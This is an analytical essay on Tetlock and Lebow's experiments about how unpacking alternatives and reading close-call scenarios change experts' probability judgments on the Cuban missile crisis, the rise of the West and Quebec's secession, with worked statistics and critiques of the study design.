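When unpacking raises a total, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and it may well be the original one. Pain in the lower right of the abdomen is a classic sign of appendicitis, so a doctor who gave gastroenteritis 31 percent because appendicitis wasn't on the list made a worse judgment than one who saw the longer list. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities described in similar detail, partly to counter overconfidence in a favorite diagnosis.

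In the heart attack case, the separate judgments were the inaccurate ones. All four averages were higher than the frequencies in published medical studies, so the physicians had not uncovered risks they would have missed with a broader question. Unpacking helps most when it reminds people of something they had missed and their answers still have to total no more than 100 percent, and it is more likely to mislead when people judge each possibility separately and nobody adds up the answers.

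An increase in judged probability after detail is added can reflect useful information. The earthquake story may have reminded students of a real danger that those who judged the flood alone had overlooked. Someone who then thinks an earthquake and flood together have a 3.1 percent chance should raise their estimate for the flood to at least 3.1 percent. Leaving it at 2.2 percent would be a mistake, because it would imply that a flood with an earthquake is more likely than a flood from any cause.

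The analyst of the border crisis must also revise some estimates, because 0.70 for peace and 0.10 for each of six kinds of violence add up to 1.30. If the figure for peace is correct, the six kinds should average 0.05, and if the figures for violence are correct, peace should fall to 0.40. Past crises could help decide between them. If 60 of 200 similar crises had turned violent, that would support the original estimate of 0.30 for violence, whereas 120 would support the unpacked total of 0.60. For a confrontation between two nuclear powers, there are too few similar cases to estimate a rate this way.

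## Two experiments on the Cuban missile crisis

Tetlock and Lebow ran two experiments on the Cuban missile crisis. In the first, only some of the experts read alternative histories before judging how likely peace had been. In the second, about half the experts divided the possible violent endings into six kinds and supplied their own reasons, and nobody read alternative histories.

The crisis began on 16 October 1962, when aides told President Kennedy that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He announced the discovery on 22 October, and two days later the navy began a blockade against ships carrying weapons to the island. The crisis ended on 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. The experts knew all this and had to judge how likely a peaceful ending had been at earlier points in the crisis.

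### The plane over Cuba

Seventy-six experts took part in the first experiment, 26 percent of those invited. One group read no scenarios. Another read three close-call scenarios in which the crisis turned violent, and a third read the same three plus nine supporting what-ifs. The experts then drew an inevitability curve for peace and an impossibility curve for the more violent endings.

In one of the close calls, an American surveillance plane is shot down over Cuba and Kennedy carries out a standing order to bomb the anti-aircraft site responsible. Only the shootdown happened. According to the National Security Archive, a Soviet missile shot down Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 on 27 October. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that at the White House that afternoon, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff,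 reported that the pilot was dead and wanted to attack the site the next day. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought the United States had to be ready to fly 500 sorties against Cuba on the first day of an attack. The note-taker summarized his view as "Invasion had become almost inevitable."

Kennedy chose to wait. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that by nine that evening he planned to bomb the anti-aircraft sites if anyone fired on American planes the next day and he knew by then how the United Nations' talks with the Russians had gone. Khrushchev gave way in the morning, so Kennedy never had to decide. The close call therefore changes a single decision, to one that his most senior general was recommending.

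The "standing order" was less automatic than the phrase implies, because Kennedy kept the decision to retaliate. The JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962) record that on 23 October he approved a plan for responding to attacks on U-2s. If an attack was clearly hostile, he could expect a recommendation to retaliate at once against the site most likely to be responsible. McNamara could make the decision only if Kennedy was unavailable and the evidence was very clear. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*, another account of the same meeting, also leaves the "prompt decision for retaliation" to the President.

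The nine what-ifs gave experts further reasons to take the three close calls seriously. The White House records contain material for many similar what-ifs. Kennedy left the afternoon meeting on 27 October to telephone the NATO commander in Paris. If he had been out of reach for longer, McNamara might have had the authority to order the strike. Eight attack aircraft were on alert, and Taylor estimated that they could destroy an anti-aircraft site within two hours. Gunners in Cuba also fired at low-flying reconnaissance planes that day. If they had shot one down as well, Kennedy would have found it harder to treat Anderson's death as an isolated incident.

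### The wrong date

The scenario has the plane shot down on 20 October, a week too early. By then Kennedy had not yet told the public about the missiles, and the blockade had not begun. The scenario also has him carry out a plan for retaliation that he did not approve until 23 October.

The mistake may be only a misprint in the article, but if the experts read it, it could have affected their answers. Specialists on the crisis would have noticed the wrong date and might have trusted all the scenarios less. Others might have accepted it and lowered their estimates of the chance of peace for the wrong part of the crisis, which matters because the curves show how the danger changed from day to day.

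A wrong date would probably have weakened the scenarios, so it doesn't undermine the finding that some experts responded to them. But it makes the failure of the extra what-ifs harder to interpret, because specialists who have already noticed an error about the central event may be little affected by further support for the story.

### Who changed their minds

Among experts with a low need for closure, those who read scenarios judged that peace became inevitable more slowly than those who did not. To illustrate with invented figures, an expert who had not read the scenarios might have put the chance of peace as of 24 October at 65 percent, and a similar expert who had read them might have put it at 50 percent. Both would still put it at 100 percent by the end of the crisis, but the second expert's estimates would stay low for longer.

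Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the surveys provided. The researchers changed what the experts had just been thinking about, and one set of experts gave different answers. At least for those experts, a long-held theory of deterrence did not fully determine their judgments about 1962.

The role of need for closure is less certain, because researchers can't randomly assign it. Experts who are comfortable with open questions may also be younger, know more about the crisis or be less committed to a particular account of it, and any of these could make them more likely to change their judgments. The groups were also small. If the three were equal in size, each had about 25 experts, and splitting them by need for closure leaves about a dozen in each half. Two or three unusual people could noticeably shift the average of a group that size.

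Whether the scenarios improved these experts' judgment is a separate question. Historians have also moved towards giving luck a larger role. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) describes how the first accounts, many of them by Kennedy's friends and aides, presented an American victory won by brilliant crisis management. Later research instead described a dangerous draw that owed much to last-minute compromise and good luck. *Facing Nuclear War* (2023), a chapter Lebow wrote with others, uses counterfactual analysis to argue that the risks of unintended escalation were higher than people generally assume. Lebow helped to design the experiment, so his agreement with the experts who changed their minds is not independent support for them. A general shift towards luck also doesn't establish whether the chance of peace on 24 October was 65 or 50 percent.

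The experts may also have learned relevant facts from the scenarios. Not everyone who studies world politics remembers that Taylor wanted to bomb the site, and learning this is a good reason, not a bias, for thinking violence was more likely. The first experiment can't separate this learning from the effect of imagining a vivid story, which is one reason the second experiment matters.

### Nine more what-ifs made no difference

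Experts who read all twelve items moved no further than those who read three. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that adding steps to a story makes it more convincing. The nine extra what-ifs added causes to stories the experts already had, and students had judged a flood more likely when an earthquake was added as its cause. If experts on world politics respond in the same way, those who read twelve items should have seen peace become inevitable even more slowly than those who read three.

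Tetlock and Lebow blame fatigue. Busy people were working through a long questionnaire and may have been skimming by the ninth or tenth what-if. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and it could be used to defend almost any failed prediction that more material will have more effect. Researchers could easily test it by spreading the what-ifs over several days, recording how long experts spend on each one, or asking afterwards what they remember. They could also put the supporting what-ifs first for half the experts. If fatigue is to blame, the what-ifs should have more effect when people are fresh.

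Other explanations fit the results equally well. Three scenarios may have been enough to make an open-minded expert think seriously about violence, so that anything more would have had little effect. Experts may also have supplied the missing causes themselves. A student in Vancouver might not think of an earthquake when asked about a flood, but a specialist who reads that Kennedy bombed an anti-aircraft site can readily think of several reasons. In Tversky and Kahneman's work, an added motive had the most effect when it was plausible but did not come to mind unprompted, and experts on the crisis would already have thought of most motives.

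Alternatively, the extra what-ifs may have made the story more believable to some readers and less believable to others, leaving the average unchanged. Learning that Kennedy might have been out of reach makes the strike easier to imagine, but it also draws attention to something that would have had to go wrong first.

In the laboratory, people usually judged the detailed story itself, whereas these experts judged peace and all the violent endings together. The extra causes could have made the bombing of the anti-aircraft site seem more likely while drawing attention away from other routes to violence, such as a clash at sea. The total for violence would then have stayed the same even though the story had become more convincing. Researchers would have to ask about the bombing separately to find out.

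"Kennedy was out of reach" and "gunners brought down a second plane" are alternative reasons for the same strike, whereas the steps of a plan must all happen. Someone who had thought of only one reason could reasonably raise the probability of a strike on hearing the other. The experiment therefore gave experts some legitimate grounds for changing their estimates, which should have made an effect of added detail easier to find, but their estimates didn't change.

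The small groups also weaken the null result. With about 25 people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as large. If only experts with a low need for closure respond to scenarios, the relevant comparison is between groups of about a dozen, and the difference would have to be more than one standard deviation for the same chance of detection. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate effect of the extra what-ifs.

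The experiment therefore provides no evidence that elaboration affects experts, though it doesn't rule out an effect. The evidence for one comes from other studies, such as the one in which forecasters in Istanbul judged a diplomatic break more likely when it followed an invasion of Poland. Those forecasters read one sentence about the near future, whereas the experts here read up to twelve items about an event that many of them had taught or written about, so it would not be surprising if added causes had less effect on them.

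### Peace first or war first

In the first experiment, Tetlock and Lebow asked some experts for the probability of peace first and others for the probability of the violent endings first, and the order affected the estimates. The two groups' first estimates added up to 1.19 on average, while each expert's own two estimates added up to 1.04 on average.

The 1.04 is close to the 1 that the complement rule requires, which suggests that an expert who has just called peace 70 percent likely remembers that answer when asked about war next. The 1.19 comes entirely from first answers, when experts had no earlier answer to be consistent with, so it is the better guide to what people say when asked only one question, as usually happens outside an experiment.

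One can work out something about the second answers as well. Suppose that equal numbers of experts answered in each order. Their first and second answers together must then average 2 × 1.04 = 2.08. The first answers account for 1.19 of this, which leaves

2.08 − 1.19 = 0.89

for the second answers. Peace and war together thus got too much probability when each question came first and too little when each came second.

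Invented figures make the pattern easier to see:

| Order of questions | Peace | Violent endings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace first | 0.70 | 0.34 | 1.04 |
| Violent endings first | 0.55 | 0.49 | 1.04 |

The answers in each row are nearly coherent, so an expert shown only their own answers would have little to correct. Yet the two groups differ by 15 percentage points on how likely peace was, solely because of the order of the questions. Across the two groups, the first answers add up to 0.70 + 0.49 = 1.19 and the second answers to 0.55 + 0.34 = 0.89.

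When experts answer both questions, they mostly adapt the second answer to the first. This makes their answers more consistent but doesn't establish which is right. Tetlock and Lebow recommend weighing the intuitions evoked by one question against those evoked by the other, but someone who does this has to be willing to change the first answer too.

The first answers totaled more than 1, although support theory predicts that judgments of two complementary possibilities will add up to 1, as they did when medical students judged whether a patient would survive. The students' question concerned a single patient with two simple outcomes, whereas "more violent endings" covers everything from a skirmish to a nuclear war, and the phrase may have led some experts to start unpacking the class in their heads. Another possible explanation is that people look for different evidence when answering each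 question. An expert might think of Kennedy's caution and Khrushchev's fear of war when asked when peace became inevitable, but of Anderson's plane when asked when violence became impossible.

Starting from the known ending and adjusting too little can't explain the total. Experts working backwards from the final day start the peace curve at 1 and the curve for the violent endings at 0. If they adjust too little, their estimates will be too high for peace and too low for violence, and the two errors should roughly cancel in the total.

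### Six kinds of violence

The second experiment, with 64 experts, addressed the possibility that the scenarios had simply given experts new information. Thirty experts served as controls and judged all the violent endings as one class. The other 34 unpacked the class into six kinds and judged each separately. They read no scenarios and had to come up with their own reasons why each kind of violence might have occurred.

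The six kinds of violence come from a tree with three levels. The first level separates fighting that stays local from fighting that spreads beyond the Caribbean. The second divides each of these into fighting with fewer than 100 casualties and fighting with at least 100. The third divides only the branches with at least 100 casualties, into conventional and nuclear fighting. The examples below draw mostly on what Kennedy's advisers discussed on 27 October and are not from the questionnaire.

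| Where | Casualties | Weapons | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Under 100 | Any | American planes bomb one anti-aircraft site |
| Local | 100 or more | Conventional | The United States invades Cuba |
| Local | 100 or more | Nuclear | Soviet troops fire a short-range nuclear weapon at the invaders |
| Wider | Under 100 | Any | Soviet fighters shoot down an American plane over Soviet territory |
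| Wider | 100 or more | Conventional | The Soviet Union attacks Turkey, and American forces attack its Black Sea fleet |
| Wider | 100 or more | Nuclear | The two countries bomb each other's cities |

Some of these were real concerns at the time. On 27 October a U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. At a meeting that day, McNamara said that the Soviet Union might attack Turkey if the United States left its missiles there, and that NATO's minimum response would be to attack the Soviet Black Sea fleet. An expert who thinks of the crisis as a dispute about Cuba could easily overlook both possibilities when giving a single estimate for "violence".

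Unpacking had a large effect. These are the average totals for peace and all the violent endings, which should be 1:

| | Low need for closure | High need for closure |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacked the violent endings | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| Judged them as one class | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| Difference | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Every average is above 1, though the controls' averages are not far above it. They are close to the 1.04 from the first experiment, in which each expert also judged peace and a single class of alternatives. Support theory and the pull towards equal shares both imply that unpacking will raise the total, and the total rose for both temperaments.

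Experts with a low need for closure, the kind who had responded to the scenarios in the first experiment, were less coherent in both rows. Taking alternatives seriously seems to help an expert imagine how 1962 might have gone wrong, but then to make it hard to reject a fifth or sixth way it might have. High-closure experts did better by this measure, though not necessarily because they knew more about the crisis, since anyone who insists that peace was certain and every alternative impossible will score a perfect 1.

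The individual errors behind the 1.38 may have been tiny. The total for low-closure experts was 0.26 higher when they unpacked. If the whole increase came from the violent endings, each of the six kinds gained only about 4 percentage points on average. The historical record can't show whether a local conventional war had a 7 percent chance or an 11 percent chance, but six such differences in the same direction are enough to make a nearly coherent set of probabilities impossible.

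New facts can't explain the increase, because the researchers supplied none. An expert who thought of Turkey while judging the wider kinds of violence already knew about it. The higher estimate may still be better if unpacking reminded experts of something relevant. The total shows only that the experts either overestimated violence or failed to lower their estimate of peace.

If low-closure experts in both groups gave peace a probability of 0.70, then the controls gave violence 0.42 and the unpackers gave it 0.68. Scaling each group's answers to total 1 would make violence about 38 percent likely for the controls and 49 percent for the unpackers. This would remove the contradiction but leave much of the difference between the groups.

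Some of the excess could come from experts misunderstanding where each story ends. Large wars usually begin with small clashes. If American planes bomb one site, Soviet troops fire back and the fighting grows into an invasion, the crisis belongs only in the category for large conventional wars. But an expert asked about local violence with fewer than 100 casualties may think of how likely the bombing was, and include cases that would have grown into larger wars. The same imagined crisis is then counted two or three times. This would still be an error, but clearer instructions could fix it. Asking experts first how likely any shooting was, and then how likely it was to spread, would prevent it.

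Unpacking also cannot remind experts of things they don't know. In 2002, the year after the article appeared, a former Soviet officer's account of events aboard a submarine near the blockade became widely known. He recalled that on 27 October, while American ships were dropping practice depth charges, the captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo before others calmed him. Historians still argue about the details. Few of the experts could have known about this incident, and an expert who gave nuclear fighting a low probability in 2001 might reasonably give it a higher one today.

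### Did unpacking loosen the hold of theory?

Belief in nuclear deterrence was less strongly correlated with resistance to close-call counterfactuals in the unpacking group (0.27) than in the control group (0.61). It accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in resistance in the unpacking group and about 37 percent in the control group.

This apparently large effect is the main support for the hopeful part of Tetlock and Lebow's argument, that thinking through specific alternatives can free experts from their theories. But the groups had only 30 and 34 people, so each correlation is quite uncertain. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap a good deal, running from about 0.32 to 0.80 for the controls and from about −0.07 to 0.56 for the unpackers.

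A standard test shows how surprising the gap would be if unpacking had no effect. Preacher (2002), in *Calculation for the Test of the Difference Between Two Independent Correlation Coefficients*, describes the procedure. One first transforms each correlation so that its sampling error no longer depends on its size. The transformation of a correlation *r* is

½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

which turns 0.61 into 0.709 and 0.27 into 0.277. One then divides the difference by its standard error, which depends on the number of people in each group minus three:

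*z* = (0.709 − 0.277) / √(1/27 + 1/31) = 0.432 / 0.263 = 1.64.

The difference has a *z* of 1.641, which is below the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. If the true correlations were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 10 percent of the time. Tetlock and Lebow might say that they were only interested in a fall in the correlation, which would allow them to use the lower threshold of 1.645, but the result is just below that too.

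Missing the threshold by this much doesn't show that unpacking had no effect on the correlation, because the groups were too small to settle the matter. MRC CBU's *Comparing correlations form two separate samples using fisher's transformation in R* gives a way to calculate how often such a test would find a significant difference. If the true correlations were 0.61 and 0.27, an experiment with groups of this size would find one only about 38 percent of the time. To raise that to 80 percent, the researchers would have needed nearly 90 experts in each group, almost three times as many as they had. A new experiment of that size would be worth running.

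Even if the difference between the correlations were reliable, it could have two explanations. If unpacking had raised every expert's estimate of violence by 20 percentage points, the correlation would have stayed at 0.61, because a correlation depends on how people differ, not on their average. A lower correlation means that either the believers' estimates shifted more than the skeptics' or the answers became noisier.

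The first possibility is the interesting one. A believer in deterrence who had never thought about a clash over Turkey had more to learn from the exercise than a skeptic who already thought the crisis extremely dangerous. But the other results don't fit it well. In the survey of covering laws, belief made the most difference among experts with a high need for closure, and in this experiment unpacking changed those experts' judgments least. Some firm believers could still have changed their minds if the high-closure skeptics didn't change theirs.

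Noise is a serious alternative explanation. Dividing a class into six kinds takes far more effort than making a single estimate, and people who are tired or unsure of the instructions make more mistakes. Those mistakes could have lowered the correlation even if the experts' theories guided them as much as before. Researchers could test this by asking the same experts to repeat the task a few weeks later. If the unpacked estimates were as stable as the others, noise would be a poor explanation.

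### Who answered, and what they may have guessed

Only about a quarter of the experts invited to the first experiment took part. This matters less here than it did in the surveys because the experiment assigned participants to groups at random, so people who enjoy counterfactuals were as likely to end up in one group as in another. The low rate still limits how far the findings generalize. If the low-closure experts who responded to scenarios were also the most willing to join such studies, the effect would be smaller in the whole profession.

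The longer versions of the task could also bias the results if some people quit halfway. An expert with little patience might finish the short questionnaire but abandon the one with twelve items to read or six kinds of violence to judge. The longer versions would then be left with the people who most enjoyed imagining alternatives, and this difference between the groups would favor the researchers' predictions.

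Politeness is harder to rule out as an explanation. An expert who receives three stories about how 1962 could have ended in war can guess that the researchers take the possibility seriously, and may adjust an answer to agree with them. Experts could draw the same conclusion from the unpacking task, which asks about six kinds of violence, two of them nuclear. Those with a low need for closure are less attached to their opinions and may also be more obliging, which would explain why their judgments shifted most.

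The null result counts somewhat against this explanation. A polite expert who had read twelve items in favor of danger should have picked up on the researchers' interest at least as readily as one who had read three. Politeness also does not explain why the totals went so far above 1, since an expert who wanted to please the researchers could have raised the chance of violence and lowered the chance of peace by the same amount. A further test could have another group unpack peace instead, into outcomes such as a secret deal over Turkey, a public one, or a Soviet retreat without any deal. If experts respond to the researchers' apparent interest, this group should give peace more probability and see the crisis as safer than the controls did. Support theory predicts the same result, so to tell the two explanations apart, it would be more useful to compare experts who knew that colleagues were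 unpacking the opposite outcome with experts who did not.

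## The experiment on the rise of the West

In a third experiment, Tetlock and Lebow tested whether unpacking also changes judgments about a process that took centuries, the rise of the West to world dominance. One might expect unpacking to matter less here than in the Cuban missile crisis, because no single decision made Europe richer and better armed than China. The crisis lasted thirteen days, its ending depended on a few men in Washington and Moscow, and a single order could have started a war. In *Unmaking the West* (2006), Tetlock, Lebow and Parker trace the choice of topic to a meeting in May 1997 and call it a "particularly demanding test case" for counterfactual methods.

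The participants were 63 members of the World History Association. Before drawing any curves, 36 of them divided the alternatives to Western dominance into five kinds: no dominant region, or dominance by China, Islam, the Mongols or another power. The other 27 were controls and treated the alternatives as one class. Everyone then drew an inevitability curve for Western dominance and an impossibility curve for the alternatives, covering the years from 1000 to 1850. These were the average totals, which should again be 1:

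| | Low need for closure | High need for closure |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacked the alternatives | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| Judged them as one class | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Difference | 0.32 | 0.18 |

As with the missile crisis, unpacking raised the total for experts of both temperaments, and raised it more for those who were comfortable with open questions. The increases were slightly larger than for the missile crisis, even though there were five kinds of alternative instead of six, but with groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

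Some of the excess may come from overlap between the categories, because the complement rule applies only to categories that don't overlap. Kublai Khan, a grandson of Genghis Khan, ruled China as emperor, and several Mongol rulers further west converted to Islam. An expert who imagines Kublai's heirs dominating the world from Beijing could reasonably count that world under both China and the Mongols.

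### A weaker link with theory

Experts' theoretical beliefs predicted their resistance to alternative histories much better in the control group (a correlation of 0.63) than among experts who had unpacked those histories in detail (0.25). Beliefs accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in resistance among the controls and about 6 percent among those who had unpacked.

The test used for the missile crisis gives a *z* of 1.81 for this difference. If unpacking had no effect on the correlation, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time. That is short of the usual standard, as the missile crisis result was, but the two results are more convincing together. If nobody took part in both experiments, one can combine them as

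(1.64 + 1.81) / √2 = 2.44,

which chance would produce less than 2 percent of the time. So the fall in the correlation is probably real. It is less clear that theory lost its influence, since unpacking may simply have made the answers noisier in both experiments.

### Certain in 1731, avoidable until 1749

The experts also contradicted themselves in a way that Tetlock and Lebow found only in this experiment. On average, they dated the inevitability of Western dominance earlier than the impossibility of every alternative:

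| | Western dominance inevitable | All alternatives impossible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 1731 | 1749 | 18 years |
| Unpacked the alternatives | 1751 | 1787 | 36 years |

An expert who gave the controls' average dates would contradict themselves by holding that in 1740 the West was certain to become dominant and that something else could still have happened. This is a more serious inconsistency than probabilities that total more than 1, which can occur even if both curves reach their endpoints on the same day, as they did for the imaginary expert on 1914.

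Experts had less opportunity to make this mistake about the missile crisis, because Khrushchev's announcement on 28 October was an obvious date for both answers, whereas the rise of the West has no such date. Some experts may also have used the words loosely, calling Western dominance "inevitable" once its probability passed 95 percent but the alternatives "impossible" only once their probability fell below 1 percent. An expert who thought the probability of the alternatives fell from 5 percent in 1731 to 1 percent in 1749 would then have given the control group's dates without being inconsistent.

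Averages can also obscure who made the mistake. The average gap would still be 18 years if 24 of the 27 controls had given the same date twice and the other three had each given two dates 162 years apart.

The gap doubled after unpacking, which loose wording doesn't explain. A more likely reason is that an expert who has listed five alternatives must rule out all of them, so the date depends on whichever stayed possible longest. Such an expert might rule out dominance by the Mongols by 1700 and by Islam by 1750, but judge that a world with no dominant region remained possible until 1787. That is a sensible way to reach a later date. The mistake is failing to apply the same reasoning when dating the point at which Western dominance became inevitable, since it could not have been inevitable while any alternative remained possible. Unpacking moved the date of impossibility by 38 years but the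 date of inevitability by only 20.

### What counts as dominance

The dates are hard to interpret because "Western dominance" can mean many things. Someone thinking of control of the oceans might choose a date in the sixteenth century. Someone thinking of rule over large Asian populations might choose 1757, when the East India Company won the battle that gave it power in Bengal. Britain did not defeat China in the First Opium War until 1842, and Europeans took most of Africa after 1880, which is later than the period the curves cover.

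This vagueness alone can produce a contradiction. An expert asked about the West may think of a modest lead in ships and guns, which Europe had early. The same expert may think of much stronger control, which came late, when asked when "no dominant region" became impossible. A world in which Europe leads but China remains independent and powerful would then count as both Western dominance and no dominant region. A clearer question, such as whether European states would control at least a third of the world's land by 1900, would prevent this.

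### Genghis Khan and the retreat from Hungary

All 63 historians had already taken part in the correlational study of the rise of the West, so the controls had also thought about close calls. If such thinking reduces hindsight bias, the comparison understates the effect of unpacking on people who haven't thought about close calls before. But the experts had also just reported their general beliefs, which may have encouraged them to give consistent answers and so raised the controls' correlation of 0.63. The experiment also can't independently confirm the earlier study, because the same people took part in both.

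One close call in that study contains a historical error. It has the Mongols continue into Europe and attributes their actual withdrawal to the death of Genghis Khan. He died in 1227 (Büntgen and Di Cosmo, 2016, *Climatic and environmental aspects of the Mongol withdrawal from Hungary in 1242*), and the Mongols did not enter Hungary until March 1241. The item probably refers to his son and successor Ögödei, who died in December 1241, a few months before the army left.

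Even with the right khan named, historians dispute whether Ögödei's death explains the Mongol withdrawal. Many long believed that the Mongol commander, Batu, turned back to help choose Ögödei's successor, but Batu stayed on the Russian steppe and never returned to Mongolia. Büntgen and Di Cosmo attribute the withdrawal to the weather. Tree rings and written records suggest warm, dry summers up to 1241 and a cold, wet start to 1242, which they think turned the Hungarian plain to marsh and left the horses short of grass. Pinke, Ferenczi and colleagues (2017) reject this in *Climate of doubt*, partly because a letter from King Béla IV to the pope indicates that the Mongols could settle and feed their herds in Hungary.

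How close the Mongols came to going further depends on why they retreated. If they left because Ögödei died, they might have continued had he lived a few more years. His survival would have changed nothing if they left for lack of grass, though a drier spring might have. Historians with no theory about the West to protect could therefore still reject the item, either because it names the wrong khan or because they think no khan's death explains the retreat. Such answers would mostly add noise, so one faulty item is unlikely to have created the link between belief and resistance.

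### Inflated alternatives or corrected hindsight?

Tetlock and Lebow offer two interpretations of their three experiments. The critical interpretation is that the more effort experts put into exploring what might have been, the more likely they are to give "too much subjective probability to too many scenarios". The totals of up to 1.41 and the doubled gap between the dates both fit this interpretation.

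On the favorable reading, unpacking corrects hindsight bias by restoring some of the uncertainty that historians lost once they knew the outcome. The later dates and the weaker correlations with theory fit this reading, as does the finding that open-minded experts saw peace in 1962 as less assured after reading scenarios. Gill and colleagues quote Aroop Mukharji and Richard Zeckhauser's warning that everyone, including professional historians, understates uncertainty to some degree when analyzing the past.

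Both readings could be true of the same expert. Suppose, for illustration, that historians judging the situation in 1600 give the alternatives a probability of 0.40 as a single class and 0.65 after unpacking. If the right figure is 0.70, unpacking reduces their error from 0.30 to 0.05. If the right figure is 0.35, it increases the error from 0.05 to 0.30. If the right figure is 0.55, hindsight made the first answer too low and unpacking made the second too high. The experiment would produce the same data in all three cases. Totals above 1 don't distinguish them either because, as with the missile crisis, the mistake could be failing to lower the estimate for what actually happened.

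Historical evidence can at least rule out some answers about particular alternatives. Chinese armies destroyed the Dzungars, the last great Mongol power on the steppe, in the 1750s, so anyone who still gave the Mongols a real chance of world dominance after that was overestimating it. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that China was much richer than any part of Europe. His view is a useful check on historians who think the outcome was settled by 1731, because he didn't know what it would be. But he could have been wrong about China, and wealth alone might not have saved it from European navies.

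### Checking theory against imagination

Tetlock and Lebow conclude that good judgment means using theory and imagination to check each other. They describe this as a search for reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy for adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they agree. An expert asks both why the West rose and how it might not have, then revises whichever answers are weaker.

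A historian might believe that competition between Europe's many states made Western dominance very likely. Imagining other outcomes can challenge that belief. Ming China sent huge fleets as far as East Africa in the early fifteenth century, and a different emperor might have kept them sailing. The historian can use the theory to reply that a court without rivals had little reason to pay for such voyages, so one enthusiastic emperor might not have changed much. But India also had many competing states for long periods, and the historian must explain why their rivalry did not have the same result. A historian with no good explanation should become less confident in the theory and lower their estimate of how likely Western dominance was.

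Gill and colleagues propose testing historians' judgment with authors including Marc Trachtenberg. He suggests a related exercise in which historians stop at any point in an argument and ask whether they could predict what came next from what they have said so far. Gill and colleagues also cite the historian Donald Kagan, who recommended being mostly a fox with a necessary element of the hedgehog.

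This advice is sensible, but following it makes judgments consistent, not necessarily accurate. Two historians might both begin with 0.70 for the West and 0.65 for the alternatives. After careful thought, one might settle on 0.70 and 0.30 and the other on 0.45 and 0.55. Each now has a coherent, reasoned view, but they disagree by 25 percentage points. The procedure also has no natural stopping point, since a hedgehog can stop after dismissing every alternative while a fox can go on finding new ones.

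Some later evidence favors open-mindedness. Tetlock reports that superforecasters, the most accurate participants in his forecasting tournaments, readily entertain counterfactuals that go against their own politics. But superforecasters may differ from other people in many ways, so this doesn't establish that unpacking would make an ordinary expert more accurate. To test that, researchers need questions whose answers they can eventually check, such as the forecasts on which Tetlock tried scenario exercises (Econlib, 2006).

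## Scenario exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan

Companies and governments hire consultants to write scenarios, partly because they hope that imagining several futures will make people less sure of the one they expect. Tetlock tried this on political experts and reported the results in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts considered whether Canada would break up and what would become of Japan's economy. Unlike the historians who judged the rise of the West, they were making forecasts, so Tetlock could compare their probabilities with what happened later.

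The Canadian exercise started with a simple question, whether Quebec would secede. As Collins describes it, Tetlock then split the question into many smaller scenarios and asked experts for the probability of each. The scenarios combined election results for the separatist party, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. For instance, an expert might have to judge the chance that separatists take office, win a referendum during a recession and leave Canada on bad terms.

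### Checking three findings

Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for Canada added up to 1.00 on average. Afterwards they added up to 1.58, and the foxes' added up to 2.09. If equal numbers of foxes and hedgehogs took part, the hedgehogs' probabilities must have added up to 2 × 1.58 − 2.09 = 1.07 on average, which made their judgments about as coherent as those of the missile crisis experts who had not unpacked anything.

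In a 2006 post at Econlib, Bryan Caplan drew three findings from the chapter: the totals for Canada averaged 158 percent (Collins gives the same figure), the exercise raised the probabilities of things that did not happen, and foxes judging their own specialty made the largest errors. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that imagining a scenario raised its probability more for foxes than for hedgehogs, and more for specialists than for "dilettantes", Tetlock's name for professionals judging a subject outside their own field. If those two differences add together, foxes judging their own specialty were affected most, as Caplan writes.

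The loss of accuracy is the least certain of the three, and LeCompte calls the evidence for it "limited". According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the foxes' scores got worse while the hedgehogs' did not change. Collins adds that the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level, so the foxes lost their usual lead.

### Sixteen stories about Quebec

The exercise mixed unpacking with elaboration. The branches divided Canada's future into separate kinds, and each branch was also a story with several steps. If the election, the referendum, the economy and the public mood could each go one of two ways, there would be 2⁴ = 16 stories, whose probabilities should add up to 1. An expert who overestimated each story's probability by 3.6 percentage points would reach a total of 1.58, and one who overestimated each by 6.8 points would reach 2.09.

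In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, Dan Gardner and Tetlock cite the chapter, along with the conjunction fallacy, to argue that experts become less accurate as they judge more complex combinations of events. LeCompte also reports that the inflation was worse with more detailed scenarios. But a more detailed tree usually has both more branches and longer stories, and either could raise the total. To separate these effects, researchers could have two groups judge the same four kinds of break-up, giving one group a phrase about each kind and the other a full page.

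### Why the foxes did worse

Foxes usually forecast better because they weigh conflicting considerations against each other. Asked whether Quebec will leave, a fox might weigh the strength of Quebec nationalism against the economic risks of independence and give a low probability. The exercise presents one story at a time, and in many of the stories nationalism prevails. A fox draws on many ideas and can usually find one that makes each story believable. A specialist also has more facts to support each story. Tetlock writes, in a passage Caplan quotes, that with such vivid images "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

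Foxes also change their minds more readily. After a forecast failed, they revised their views by about 59 percent of the amount Bayes' rule required, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs. This readiness helps when events are real, but foxes may have responded to imagined events somewhat as they would to real ones.

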